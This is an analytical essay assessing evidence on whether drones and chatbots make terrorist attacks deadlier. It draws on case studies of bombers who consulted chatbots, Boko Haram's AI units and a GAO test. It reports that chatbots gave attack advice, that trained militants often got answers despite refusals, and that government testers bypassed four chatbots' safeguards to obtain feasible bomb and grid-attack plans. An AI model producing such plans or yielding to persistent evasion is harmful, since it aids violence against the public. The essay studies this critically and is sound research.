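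A beginner would probably miss more often than Jajcay's team, and so would gain more from automatic guidance. But the 10 per cent hit rate reported for new pilots comes from a heavily jammed front, and doesn't show how often they would hit an undefended target. FPV drones are also unusually hard to fly. Ordinary consumer drones stabilise themselves, so their buyers already get some of the benefit of automation.

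Automatic guidance might, however, help attackers reach protected events and political leaders, where today they would probably fail or not try. Signal blockers ruined the Caracas attack, if the organiser's account is true. Automatic guidance could therefore lead to more assassinations without many more deaths per attack.

The Ukrainian results also depend on an industry. Molloy counts more than 500 companies that together made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, and describes a separate branch of the armed forces that only operates unmanned systems. Even with that support, about a quarter of the drones Jajcay's team received had faults that kept them on the ground. Jack Watling of RUSI told Forces News that "the bit that flies is very easy to make", and that it is harder to train pilots, get drones to the right place and update them so that they keep working. A small cell can't test a weapon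 hundreds of times, and each test might expose the cell. It also has to find its own explosives, whereas an army issues them to its crews.

Long-range attacks need still more preparation. One operator of Ukraine's long-range drones told CSIS that for each mission he receives a 15-to-20-page plan written by analysts he never meets. The sceptics are right that most of the work for these attacks comes before the launch.

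The best counterargument is that software can replace skill. Jajcay says a basic pilots' course takes about five weeks and real proficiency takes months. According to the CSIS interviews, learning to use the automatic functions takes between half an hour and a day. A pilot's skill is tacit knowledge, but once software can perform the same task, anyone with a copy can do it. If finished drones with automatic guidance become cheap and easy to buy, attackers will not need Ukraine's factories or its years of testing, because others will already have built and tested the drones.

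*Why the Flying IED Threat Has Barely Started* (Jacobsen, 2016) made an early version of this argument. Jacobsen had run a non-profit that built drones to carry aid into besieged Syrian towns, and had seen many crashes and a serious fire. He thought that unreliable technology was holding terrorists back and that attacks would increase sharply once dependable systems went on sale. He also thought the consumer drones of the time were poorly suited to attacks. The Islamic State's drone campaign peaked within months, so the increase came sooner than he expected and with worse equipment, but each attack killed few people.

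Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider what terrorists might learn from war zones in general. Using a similar formula, they judge that such learning is unlikely to raise the number of attempts at catastrophic terrorism but likely to raise the success rate. They consider greater severity only "a realistic possibility", which in British intelligence usage means slightly less than even odds. They judge the direction of change but not its size, and they assume that violent groups obtain capable AI.

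They write that human skill has spread so far, but AI knowledge has not. Their main example is Mexico, where drone attacks by cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with 260 more in the first half of 2023. People linked to cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but those reports came after the rise. The Mexican figures show that armed groups can adopt drones quickly, but not that the war in Ukraine caused the rise or that automatic guidance played any part in it.

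### Would terrorists use several drones at once?

*A Plague of Locusts?* (2022), by Zachary Kallenborn, Gary Ackerman and Philipp Bleek, is a preliminary assessment of the threat of multi-drone terrorism. Attackers used more than one drone in both Caracas and Homs. Whether terrorists would do so more often depends partly on what the extra drones achieve.

For an attacker who needs only one hit, such as an assassin, extra drones can make up for poor accuracy. If each drone has a chance p of hitting, the chance that at least one of n drones hits is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Five drones that each hit 15 per cent of the time give a 56 per cent chance, while a single drone with 75 per cent accuracy does better than all five. (The formula assumes that the drones fail independently. One jammer might stop them all, in which case the extra drones add much less.)

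For an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible, the expected number of hits is the number of drones multiplied by their accuracy (n × p). The same five drones would average 0.75 hits at 15 per cent accuracy and 3.75 at 75 per cent. Automation could raise deaths per attack most in this case, which is also the closest to what Brundage and colleagues feared in 2018. But the attack needs five working bombs, and software that can coordinate eight drones does not help someone who struggles to acquire one bomb.

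Jacobsen warned that launching many drones is much harder than launching one. A team at the Naval Postgraduate School in California flew 50 at once, but spent much of two years on details such as storage, checks and launch procedures. Ukrainian units have had far more practice than any terrorist group, and in 2025 they typically used three drones at a time.

Coordination software would be most useful to an organised group with plenty of munitions but too few pilots. The Azawad Liberation Front, which was short of operators in Mali, seems to fit that description better than any cell in Europe or the United States.

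## Attackers who consulted chatbots

Some attackers have already used chatbots for the preparation that sceptics call the hard part of an attack. In October 2026 the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, published *Tell me how to make a bomb*, an analysis of twelve violent plots in Europe and North America whose planners had used chatbots. The paper covers the use of AI to prepare or carry out an attack and excludes the many militants who use it only for propaganda. The researchers had identified at least eleven such plots since the start of 2025, so the twelfth is presumably older.

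The best-known early case is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested with a crossbow at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a chatbot he treated as his girlfriend. Any effect the chatbot had was probably on his willingness to attack, since buying a crossbow requires no technical advice.

A collection like ICCT's can include a plot only if someone discovers that AI was used and makes it public, and the first public statements often give little detail. In late August 2026, police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack motivated by extremist beliefs. They alleged that the teenager had used AI in "the potential planning", which doesn't show how much the AI contributed. More is publicly known about three bombings.

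### Las Vegas

On 1 January 2025 a serving soldier in the US Army's Special Forces parked a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the truck exploded. Seven people had minor injuries and nobody else died.

Logs from the investigation showed that he had asked ChatGPT for guidance on explosives and evading the police, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The local sheriff said it was the first attack in the United States he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replied that the answers contained information already public on the internet and warnings against illegal activity.

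The soldier had years of military training, guns and enough money to rent the truck, so he needed a chatbot less than most attackers would. His final step was to drive to a hotel and park, which automation could not have improved. The device limited the toll, and perhaps his intentions did too. In notes he left, he called the explosion a wake-up call and denied that it was terrorism.

AI may even have made this attack less deadly, if easy advice on explosives led the attacker to choose a bomb over a shooting. A Special Forces soldier who fired into a New Year's crowd could have killed many people. There is no evidence that he considered doing so. But claims of uplift in this case also depend on a guess about what he would have done without ChatGPT, since there is no evidence that he would have given up the attack.

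### Palm Springs

On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The blast killed him and injured four other people. The FBI called it terrorism. The bomber believed that people should not have children, which explains his choice of target.

The Palm Springs explosion was powerful, unlike the one in Las Vegas. An FBI official described the site as probably the largest bombing scene the bureau had dealt with in southern California. But it was a Saturday and the clinic had no patients inside. In Oklahoma City, 361 people were in the building when the bomb went off. Planning was therefore the stage that limited the toll in Palm Springs, because the bomber picked a place and time with few people in reach. He could have learned when the clinic was busy from a chatbot, but also from the sign on its door, and he may not have been trying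 to kill patients.

Federal prosecutors said in their complaint against Daniel Park, an alleged accomplice, that a user they believed to be the bomber had asked an AI chat program about explosives in January, a few days before Park came to stay with him. They also alleged that Park had sent him much of the material for the bomb and that the two experimented together during Park's stay of about two weeks. Park died in custody in June 2025, so no jury weighed these claims.

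If the prosecutors were right, the bomber had two weeks of practice and a collaborator who shared his beliefs and supplied him. A chatbot could have replaced some of the discussion between the two men, but not the deliveries. A self-driving car would not have made a difference either, since the bomber seems to have wanted to die.

### Delhi

The car bomb that exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi on 10 November 2025 killed 11 people, according to India's National Investigation Agency (NIA). In a 7,500-page charge sheet filed the following May, the agency alleged that Jasir Bilal Wani used YouTube and ChatGPT to research rockets and IEDs, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *NIA*. Investigators call him the "in-house engineer" of a group linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch.

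The only search the newspaper quotes from the charge sheet was about rockets. Jasir and others allegedly tested rockets in a forest in Kashmir, but the attack that killed people in Delhi used a car bomb.

Jasir's alleged connection to the car is less direct. Investigators say he ordered parts, some of which the driver, a doctor named Umer un Nabi, later used in the bomb. They also say that Umer had researched rockets himself and guided Jasir's work. Jasir later showed bomb-disposal experts that he could build a working rocket, but he could have learned how from ChatGPT, YouTube, Umer or the tests in the forest.

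The group had many resources besides a chatbot. Asianet Newsable's *2025 Red Fort blast* (2026) reports that investigators trace the conspiracy to a secret meeting in Srinagar in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year, so the plot probably predates it. According to ThePrint, the NIA had charged 13 people by June 2026, including Umer, who died in the explosion. Several of the 13 were doctors. Umer allegedly paid for Jasir's purchases, and Jasir repeatedly stayed at the university where three of the doctors worked.

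Arrests probably limited the death toll more than any lack of knowledge did. Earlier that day, police had announced that they had detained other members of the group and seized a large store of explosive material, which therefore never reached a target. The group had the driver it needed for the final step. It also had two drones, which Umer allegedly wanted Jasir to adapt for attacks on security installations, but those attacks never happened.

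CSIS cites the charge sheet as an example of how AI can make people with little technical expertise more capable, which is a fair reading of the rocket allegations. OECD's *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, goes too far. Its AI-generated summary states that the misuse of ChatGPT "directly contributed" to the deadly explosion. The OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view. The reported allegations establish that a member of the group consulted ChatGPT and that the group later killed 11 people, but not that those people would have survived if he had used only YouTube.

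### More than 30 cases and 70 deaths

The most widely quoted count has the same problem. It comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a watchdog that works with the United Nations. Its founder, Adam Hadley, wrote in July 2026 that the group's incident tracker held more than 30 cases in which AI had served as an "operational assistant" in a real plot or attack. WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026) quotes him as saying that the cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were "linked to more than 70 deaths". Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, a Czech news report, gave the same totals in November, though its headline calls the deaths "confirmed". Investigators can confirm that the people died and that the attackers had used AI without showing that AI contributed to the deaths.

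These totals imply a little over two deaths per case, close to the average of 2.14 per terrorist attack between 1970 and 2019. The similarity means very little, because the tracker includes plots that never led to an attack, which lowers its average. Police and journalists also probably search an attacker's chat history more thoroughly after a massacre than after a failed arson, which would raise it.

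The tally also covers more than terrorism. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) describes its scope as public cases of "terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence". In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in an attack that included a school shooting. No political aim has come to light, so the attack would not be terrorism under START's definition. If the tally includes Tumbler Ridge, as seems likely, that attack accounts for eight of the 70 deaths.

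A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people and wounded five, also has no established political aim. *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT* (Bond, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting. The attorney general says the suspect asked ChatGPT about guns and ammunition, and when the campus would be busiest.

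Advice on timing could make an attack deadlier, because the death toll depends heavily on how many people are within reach. But the suspect was a student at the university and could easily have found out when the campus was full without a chatbot.

| Attack | Killed, not counting the attacker | Political aim | Reported use of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | 0 | Yes, though the attacker denied that it was terrorism | Explosives, evading the police |
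| Florida State University, April 2025 | 2 | None established | Guns, ammunition, busy times |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | 0 | Yes | Explosives |
| School in Finland, May 2025 | 0 | None stated | Manifesto and plan |
| Delhi, November 2025 | 11 | Yes | Rockets and IEDs |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | 8 | None established | Conversations about gun violence |

*Six attacks by people who had reportedly used chatbots. They are among the best-known cases, so they do not give a reliable average.*

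The Finnish case shows how hard it can be to classify motives. A 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school, and ASIS International reports that he had spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot. Cook (2026), in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*, reports that the boy wrote of wanting to do something "significant" and "exciting" and gave no political motive. Yet researchers at the Global Network on Extremism and Technology saw similarities to other attacks by misogynists, some of whom have a political programme.

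Officials now use the term "nihilistic violent extremism" for attacks by people who seek excitement, or status in an online community. Europol keeps no statistics on it, partly because definitions differ and some of the acts are ordinary crimes.

These attacks are still worth studying, because if a chatbot helps a school shooter plan, it could help a terrorist with the same weapon in the same way. But the deaths in Tumbler Ridge can't be counted as terrorism deaths. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) compares how four categories of attackers and extremists misuse AI tools, because their methods may differ as much as their motives do.

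### Deaths with AI and deaths from AI

The number of deaths AI caused in an attack depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose an attack killed D people, and that without AI the attacker would have killed the same number with probability w and nobody otherwise. The expected number of deaths due to AI is then D × (1 − w). For the 11 deaths in Delhi, a w of 90 per cent gives about one death due to AI and a w of 10 per cent gives about ten, but the record of the attack would be the same in either case.

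AI can also make an attack less deadly, as it may have in Las Vegas. The known cases leave out attackers whose use of AI nobody discovered, so the 70 deaths are not an upper limit on the deaths AI has caused overall.

A count of deaths linked to chatbots will grow as more people use them, even if chatbots have no effect on attacks. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, counts 50 people killed in 39 extremist or grievance-based attacks in the United States in 2025. If the attackers responsible for 20 of those deaths had consulted a chatbot about something related to the attack, a tracker could link those deaths to AI, even though all 50 people would have died anyway. Nobody tallies deaths linked to search engines, which the New Orleans attacker used for much of his research.

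The title *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) could be accurate even if attacks did not become more dangerous. Reported use among attackers could have surged because use surged among everyone, or because investigators started asking for chat logs.

ISD reports that American deaths more than quadrupled in the same year, which implies about 12 deaths in 2024, while the combined number of attacks and plots rose by only 27 per cent. AI doesn't seem to explain the difference. The New Orleans truck ramming, which ISD presumably includes, killed 14 people, whereas the chatbot users in Las Vegas and Palm Springs killed only themselves and the Florida State shooting killed two. ISD also found that tactics and the characteristics of attackers were consistent with the year before, which isn't what one would expect if a new tool had transformed what attackers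 could do.

### What would show uplift

One way to measure AI's effect would be to compare attackers who used it with similar attackers who didn't. ISD's figures give a rough baseline, since 39 of the 74 American attacks and plots in 2025 (53 per cent) went ahead. At that rate, about six of any twelve plots would go ahead on average. Nine or more would go ahead by chance about 10 per cent of the time, and ten or more about 3 per cent of the time. A sample the size of ICCT's could therefore show only a very large effect on whether plots go ahead. An effect on deaths would be even harder to detect, since a single massacre can change the average.

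A fair comparison would also match AI users and other attackers by age, experience, weapon and whether they had accomplices. Cook reports that about a third of the people arrested on suspicion of terrorism in the EU in 2025 were under 18. If teenagers use chatbots more than experienced militants do, AI users could have a worse record than other attackers even if AI helped every one of them.

A chat log can help police uncover a plot, so the known cases of AI use may overrepresent plots that failed.

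The other kind of evidence would be a task that an attacker could not have done without a chatbot. Chat logs make this unusually easy to look for, since they record what a person asked and when. The most convincing case would be a plotter who failed at something, described the failure to a chatbot, followed the answer and then succeeded. The two men whose car bombs failed in London in 2007 would have been good candidates if today's chatbots had existed. Investigators have not publicly described such a case in Las Vegas, Palm Springs or Delhi. The rocket tests in Kashmir come closest, but Jasir had several sources of help.

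After Las Vegas, and again after the Florida State shooting, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given information that people could find elsewhere online. Even if that is true of each answer, the chatbot may still have provided some uplift, because a plotter may not know what to search for, or may find contradictory pages and trust the wrong one. CSIS points out that a chatbot can also help a user work through a problem step by step. To show that such help mattered, though, investigators would need evidence that the attacker had been stuck.

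A full count must also subtract the attacks that chatbots help to prevent. Bond reports, citing Canadian court filings, that OpenAI's systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations about gun violence, and that worried staff recommended telling the police. The company's leaders decided against it and banned the user. According to Novinky.cz, this happened eight months before the shooting. Unless the attacker found another account or chatbot, any practical help from AI ended then.

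A call to the police might have stopped the shooting, though they might have found too little to act on. OpenAI has since said it is overhauling how it refers accounts to the police. If companies report such users more often, consulting a chatbot could become one of the riskier steps in a plot, at least for people who use a commercial service that keeps records.

A chatbot's effect is hard to measure from individual attacks, because nobody can rerun an attack without the chatbot. Researchers can at least compare the attacks of a long-running armed group, such as Boko Haram, before and after it adopted AI. In an experiment, they can give a chatbot to some participants and withhold it from others.

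## Boko Haram's use of AI

Boko Haram has been fighting the Nigerian state since 2009, and the conflict has killed about 43,000 people. Its two main factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS), split in 2016 and are rivals. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, a study of how both factions use AI. Unlike the lone attackers who consulted chatbots, the factions had trainers, specialist staff and rules about who could ask the AI questions.

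### The interviews

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she says she had worked on the case for almost a decade and still needed to build a lot of trust. The interviewees included former commanders.

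*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to the summer of 2025 and early 2026, but most of the events they describe are older. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that the accounts cover 2023 and 2024, and that only one person could describe AI use in 2025. The study therefore does not cover the much more capable chatbots released since then or their newer safeguards.

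Juelich's evidence also relies on memory and testimony. She interviewed each person about twice on average, which gave her some chance to notice inconsistencies, and members of two rival factions gave similar accounts. But the 27 people who were willing to talk are not a random sample of those who have left. GPPi's *Managing Armed Group Defections* puts the number of exits at 160,000 by March 2024. Ordinary fighters could not use the chatbots, so any account they gave of chatbot use would be partly hearsay.

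### Training and specialist units

Former ISWAP members described repeated training sessions by foreign operatives between 2023 and 2025, including one that brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes dozens of members watching a big screen while visitors they called "the white guys" demonstrated chatbots. A former commander said it was the first time he had seen OpenAI's logo. The trainers, who probably belonged to the Islamic State's wider network, supplied laptops and kept giving advice afterwards. JAS also received training, through different jihadist contacts.

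Both factions then set up AI units behind the front line. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts the units' size at five to 20 people. The units asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and trained other members. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions with several companies so they could compare answers.

Boko Haram let only commanders of middle rank and above use the AI tools, so everyone else had to pass questions up and wait for answers. Juelich explains in the podcast discussion *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026) that the group relies heavily on coercion and doesn't trust its foot soldiers. It restricts their phones and internet access for the same reason.

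The units' staff included bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers, according to The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*. In Boko Haram, then, AI mostly helped people who already had technical skills or command experience, whereas CSIS expects low-level actors to gain most. A unit with its own staff and accounts might also preserve some expertise when specialists die, which the Islamic State failed to do in Mosul. But Juelich says the group sees a shortage of technically skilled people as its main limitation, so chatbots have not removed the need for them.

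### What the factions asked for

| Stage | Uses that former members described |
|---|---|
| Planning | Deciding how many fighters to send, responding to new army defences, logistics, secrecy |
| Acquisition and repair | Identifying captured weapons, maintaining and improving weapons |
| Execution | Advice on changing tactics during an operation |
| Review afterwards | Working out why an attack failed and what to change |

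*Reported uses of AI by both factions, from HSToday, ASIS International, and Byman and colleagues.*

Most of these uses fall outside the final step, and even during an attack, people used the chatbot for advice, not to control a weapon. The sceptics' second premise, that execution is the part AI automates, is therefore wrong for Boko Haram. The group's drones, which ISWAP has used in only a few attacks, are a separate technology.

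Boko Haram gets much of its equipment by raiding army bases. When fighters took a weapon they didn't recognise, they used to ask contacts in the Islamic State and wait for a reply or a visiting trainer. Now a commander can use AI to look up the weapon and learn how to maintain it. The group could already get this knowledge, so AI's contribution was speed. Faster answers could still lead to more attacks, or better-armed ones, if a weapon would otherwise have sat unused for weeks.

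Former members also said that AI had helped them make more powerful explosives, though some people died in experiments after apparently following its advice. It is unclear whether the advice was wrong or they misapplied it.

The chatbots refused some requests, but former members said trained users could often get answers anyway. In The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, a Google spokesman says the company's experts reviewed the research and found the responses not specific or detailed enough to result in misuse. Google has an interest in that conclusion and can speak only for its own chatbot, Gemini. The factions also used ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

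### The trench

A defensive trench reportedly stopped ISWAP fighters who attacked a Nigerian army base on motorcycles. A former member told Juelich that the group had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film and used AI to learn how to do it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) records that 18 fighters reportedly died in training and eight mastered the jump. In a later assault, the attackers reportedly crossed the trenches.

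Execution had limited the first attack because the fighters could not reach the people they wanted to kill. The chatbot's advice came during planning but helped with execution. This partly contradicts CSIS, which argues that AI can't remove constraints such as inexperience and poor technique. The fighters still had to practice the jump after the chatbot explained it, and more than two died for each one who succeeded. Automatic guidance would have changed little, since the obstacle was getting armed people over a ditch.

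It isn't clear that the jump made the second attack deadly. The database's editors tentatively match it to an assault on the town of Kukawa on 25 November 2024, relying on a Nigerian news report that does not mention AI. In the report's headline, the state governor, Babagana Zulum, hails the army's "decisive defeat" of the attackers, though governors tend to praise their own side. If the match is correct, AI helped ISWAP get into a battle that it then lost.

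Other fighters may also have influenced the tactic. Jamestown Foundation's *ISWAP Raids in Northeastern Nigeria Upset Regional Status Quo* describes the motorcycle units ISWAP used at Buni Gari in May 2025 as uncharacteristic of the group, and notes that ISWAP's counterpart in the Sahel had used such units before.

### Twenty fighters instead of two hundred

Another former fighter said the group once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60. He said that with AI's help, "we learned that it sometimes makes sense to only send 20". Most commanders would have learned something from such losses without AI, but several former members said it had helped them coordinate smaller units.

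This change could raise total deaths while lowering deaths per attack. In an invented example, an assault by 200 fighters kills 40 people and an assault by 20 kills ten. If the 200 fighters split into ten groups and found ten suitable targets, they would kill 100 people in total but only ten per attack. The deadliest attacks of 2025 worldwide were assaults by armed groups that depended mainly on having many fighters, which is some reason to expect smaller units to kill fewer people each time.

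Smaller units also put fewer fighters at risk. A group that loses fewer men can keep attacking for longer, an advantage that measures of lethality would not capture either. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* suggests that such a force may be harder to defeat by attrition.

### Did the attacks become deadlier?

Vision of Humanity, which belongs to the Institute for Economics & Peace, reports that ISWAP's attacks rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025. The 92 attacks killed 384 people, an average of 4.2 per attack, which is more than twice the world average. The article gives no death toll for 2024 or earlier, so these figures don't show whether the group's attacks became deadlier.

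National figures allow a rough estimate of how many people ISWAP killed in 2024. Terrorism deaths in Nigeria rose by 46 per cent to 750 in 2025, an increase of about 236. If ISWAP was responsible for the whole increase, and all 384 people it killed in 2025 died in Nigeria, it killed about 148 people in 2024. That would be 7.4 deaths per attack, and the rate would have fallen by almost half in 2025.

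ISWAP's deaths per attack could have risen only if it killed fewer than 84 people in 2024. Its toll would then have grown by more than 300, while the toll from all other groups in Nigeria would have fallen by at least 64. That is possible, but allAfrica's *Boko Haram's Resurgence Deepens Complex Security Crisis in Nigeria, Chad, Others* describes a comeback by JAS, with former fighters rejoining. The figures fit a large rise in the number of attacks better than a rise in deaths per attack.

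Comparing attack counts from 2024 and 2025 is a poor test of AI's effect. The training reportedly began around 2023, and most of the use that former members described dates from 2024, so 2024 cannot serve as a baseline without AI. ISWAP carried out only 20 recorded attacks that year, when its AI units were supposedly already at work. The benefits may have taken time to appear, or the surge in 2025 may have had other causes.

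The recovery had many other causes. ISWAP began a major offensive against fortified army camps in 2025. ISS's *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* attributes much of the recovery to informers, infiltration of the security forces and surveillance, including by drone. Analysts in the Washington Examiner's *ISIS on the march in Nigeria after years on defense* describe an overstretched Nigerian army. Cross-border cooperation had also suffered since Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS. *Unseen advances quiet offensives* (2025), a report on ISWAP's resurgence, calls the military and political response largely reactive.

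AI's effect is especially hard to isolate because the foreign trainers also teach other skills. In 2026, ten trainers from Iraq, Chechnya and Libya arrived to teach ISWAP fighters to use anti-aircraft weapons, according to ISS's *Fragmented security allows terrorists cross mobility across Lake Chad and Sahel*. If a faction improves after its foreign contacts increase, the chatbots may account for only part of the improvement, or none of it.

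### Adoption and effect

Juelich concludes that researchers had significantly underestimated how far terrorist groups have adopted AI, and good evidence supports this. In June 2025, GNET (2025), a research network that studies extremism and technology, still described African groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated, citing ISWAP's use of it to edit videos and messages. If the interviews are accurate, ISWAP had by then been training commanders to use AI for about two years. Researchers had mostly studied what militants posted online, which includes propaganda but not commanders' questions to chatbots. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find.

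According to HSToday, the study puts no figure on the group's gains from AI, and it doesn't argue that any attack would have been impossible without the chatbots. ASIS International quotes the study as saying that several improvements together enabled complex operations that would be "impossible with any single enhancement alone". This compares the combined improvements with any one of them, and leaves open whether the group could have made them without AI.

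Those who expect AI to have only modest effects, such as CSIS and Broekaert and Clarke, can therefore accept nearly everything the former members said. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert who takes the threat seriously, similarly describes the group's use of AI as practical help that removes obstacles, with little sign of futuristic weapons, in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes Juelich's judgement that the group's use remains conventional, though some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons.

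The disagreement is mostly over the combined effect of many small improvements. Daniel Byman, who co-wrote the CSIS brief, introduced Juelich's December article by saying that Boko Haram had used AI to make itself "more deadly". Former members' accounts of better weapons and coordination make that plausible, but deaths per attack do not yet confirm it. Juelich's accounts give more reason to expect frequent attacks and fewer losses among the attackers than to expect more deaths per attack.

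Boko Haram may not be typical either. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar at American University, thinks AI has so far helped Somalia's government more than al-Shabaab. Cameras across Mogadishu now monitor vehicles, number plates and drivers, which Bacon says has greatly reduced al-Shabaab's ability to use vehicle bombs there. American air strikes have also made the group wary of phones and the internet, and it is already busy learning to use drones. Bacon says a government can use the same cameras against its political opponents, and she doesn't expect al-Shabaab to lag behind permanently.

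## Tests of whether chatbots can plan an attack

Former Boko Haram members mostly described chatbots from 2023 and 2024. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested newer ones. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced a feasible attack plan in less than 12 hours.

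### Four plans

The testers used two scenarios, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). In one they asked for help with an IED that could cause mass casualties, and in the other with an attack on the electrical grid that would cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that they tested each chatbot only once. GAO has not revealed which chatbot produced which plan, and the companies did not know about the tests while they were happening.

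In the first scenario, both chatbots proposed a vehicle bomb, one at a hotel and the other at a convention centre, and gave an exact date and time. In the second, one proposed attacking substations with a drone and the other with firearms. The requests triggered every chatbot's safeguards, which the testers then bypassed.

Investigators checked whether the chatbots' plans were feasible by doing their own research, watching the proposed sites and interviewing experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. At least one chatbot had given enough information to help someone make a very large IED.

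The plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place, and that investigators found high walls at another site that would have made the targets hard to see. Such errors could make an attack fail if the attacker trusted the chatbot, but someone who visited the site beforehand would probably notice them.

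"Feasible" here means the plan could work if someone carried it out properly. A bomb-squad commander can say whether a device would explode if built as described, but not whether a particular beginner could build it. Even a doctor and an engineer failed to make working car bombs in London in 2007.

The testers also built nothing and bought no materials, so no seller had a chance to report them. According to ABC News, Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried to use its model to build missiles and failed. Missiles are much harder to make than car bombs, so the failure is only weak evidence about the GAO plans, but it does show that access to a leading chatbot isn't enough to build every weapon.

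### How hard the testers had to try

A single success per chatbot shows that the safeguards can fail, but not how often. If such attempts worked only half the time, all four would succeed about 6 per cent of the time, so the true success rate for testers like these is probably above half. It could be much lower for a less skilled or less patient person.

FedScoop reports that the testers sent one company's chatbot more than 300 prompts. The company told GAO that about a third of the answers were harmless, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directs technology audits at GAO, replied that "those safeguards didn't work" because the testers had still got what they wanted.

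Walsh is right that a chatbot that refuses a hundred times and then answers has not kept the information from anyone. But a hundred refusals give the company a good reason to look at the account. If the company suspends it, a tester has lost a little time, but a real plotter may have drawn the attention of the police. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. The referrals presumably cover many kinds of threat, most of them unrelated to terrorism.

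All four companies told the office that they had improved their products since the tests. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, and said it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any one of them can be defeated. It also said it could not verify the findings, and it objected to the comparison between models. Google pointed out that the testers had used earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remains. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it tries to make each release safer.

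Anthropic's objection to comparing the models is fair, because each was tested only once and on a different scenario. Google's reply is harder to assess. Newer models may refuse more reliably, but they are also more capable, so any plan that gets past their safeguards may contain fewer errors such as misplaced roads.

### What the saved time is worth

GAO found that the information in the plans was not new, but the chatbots put it together within hours, "rather than weeks or months". GAO adds that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its summary reports no comparison with people who planned the same attacks without AI, so the time saved is an estimate. Measuring it would require giving two similar groups the same task and only one of them a chatbot.

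Even if the estimate is right, the effect on a whole plot may be modest. The Oklahoma City bombers spent months getting materials and money. If a plot takes 20 weeks, including four weeks of research, a chatbot that cuts the research to a day would shorten the plot to about 16 weeks. An organised group that began each plot as soon as it finished the last could then carry out up to 25 per cent more attacks in the same time. The time saved would not increase the number of attacks by a person who dies or goes to prison after the first one.

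Saving time could make that person more likely to go through with an attack. During four weeks of research, he might lose interest, get stuck or say something that worries his mother, as happened with the alleged plot against the White House event. If a chatbot gives him a complete plan by the evening, there is less time for any of this to happen before he starts acquiring what he needs. Any such effect would increase the number of attacks rather than how deadly each one is.

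The timing in the two bomb plans does concern lethality, because the chatbots chose dates when scheduled public events would bring in crowds. The Palm Springs bombing hit a clinic with no patients inside, and advice on timing could have made it far deadlier, if that was what the bomber wanted.

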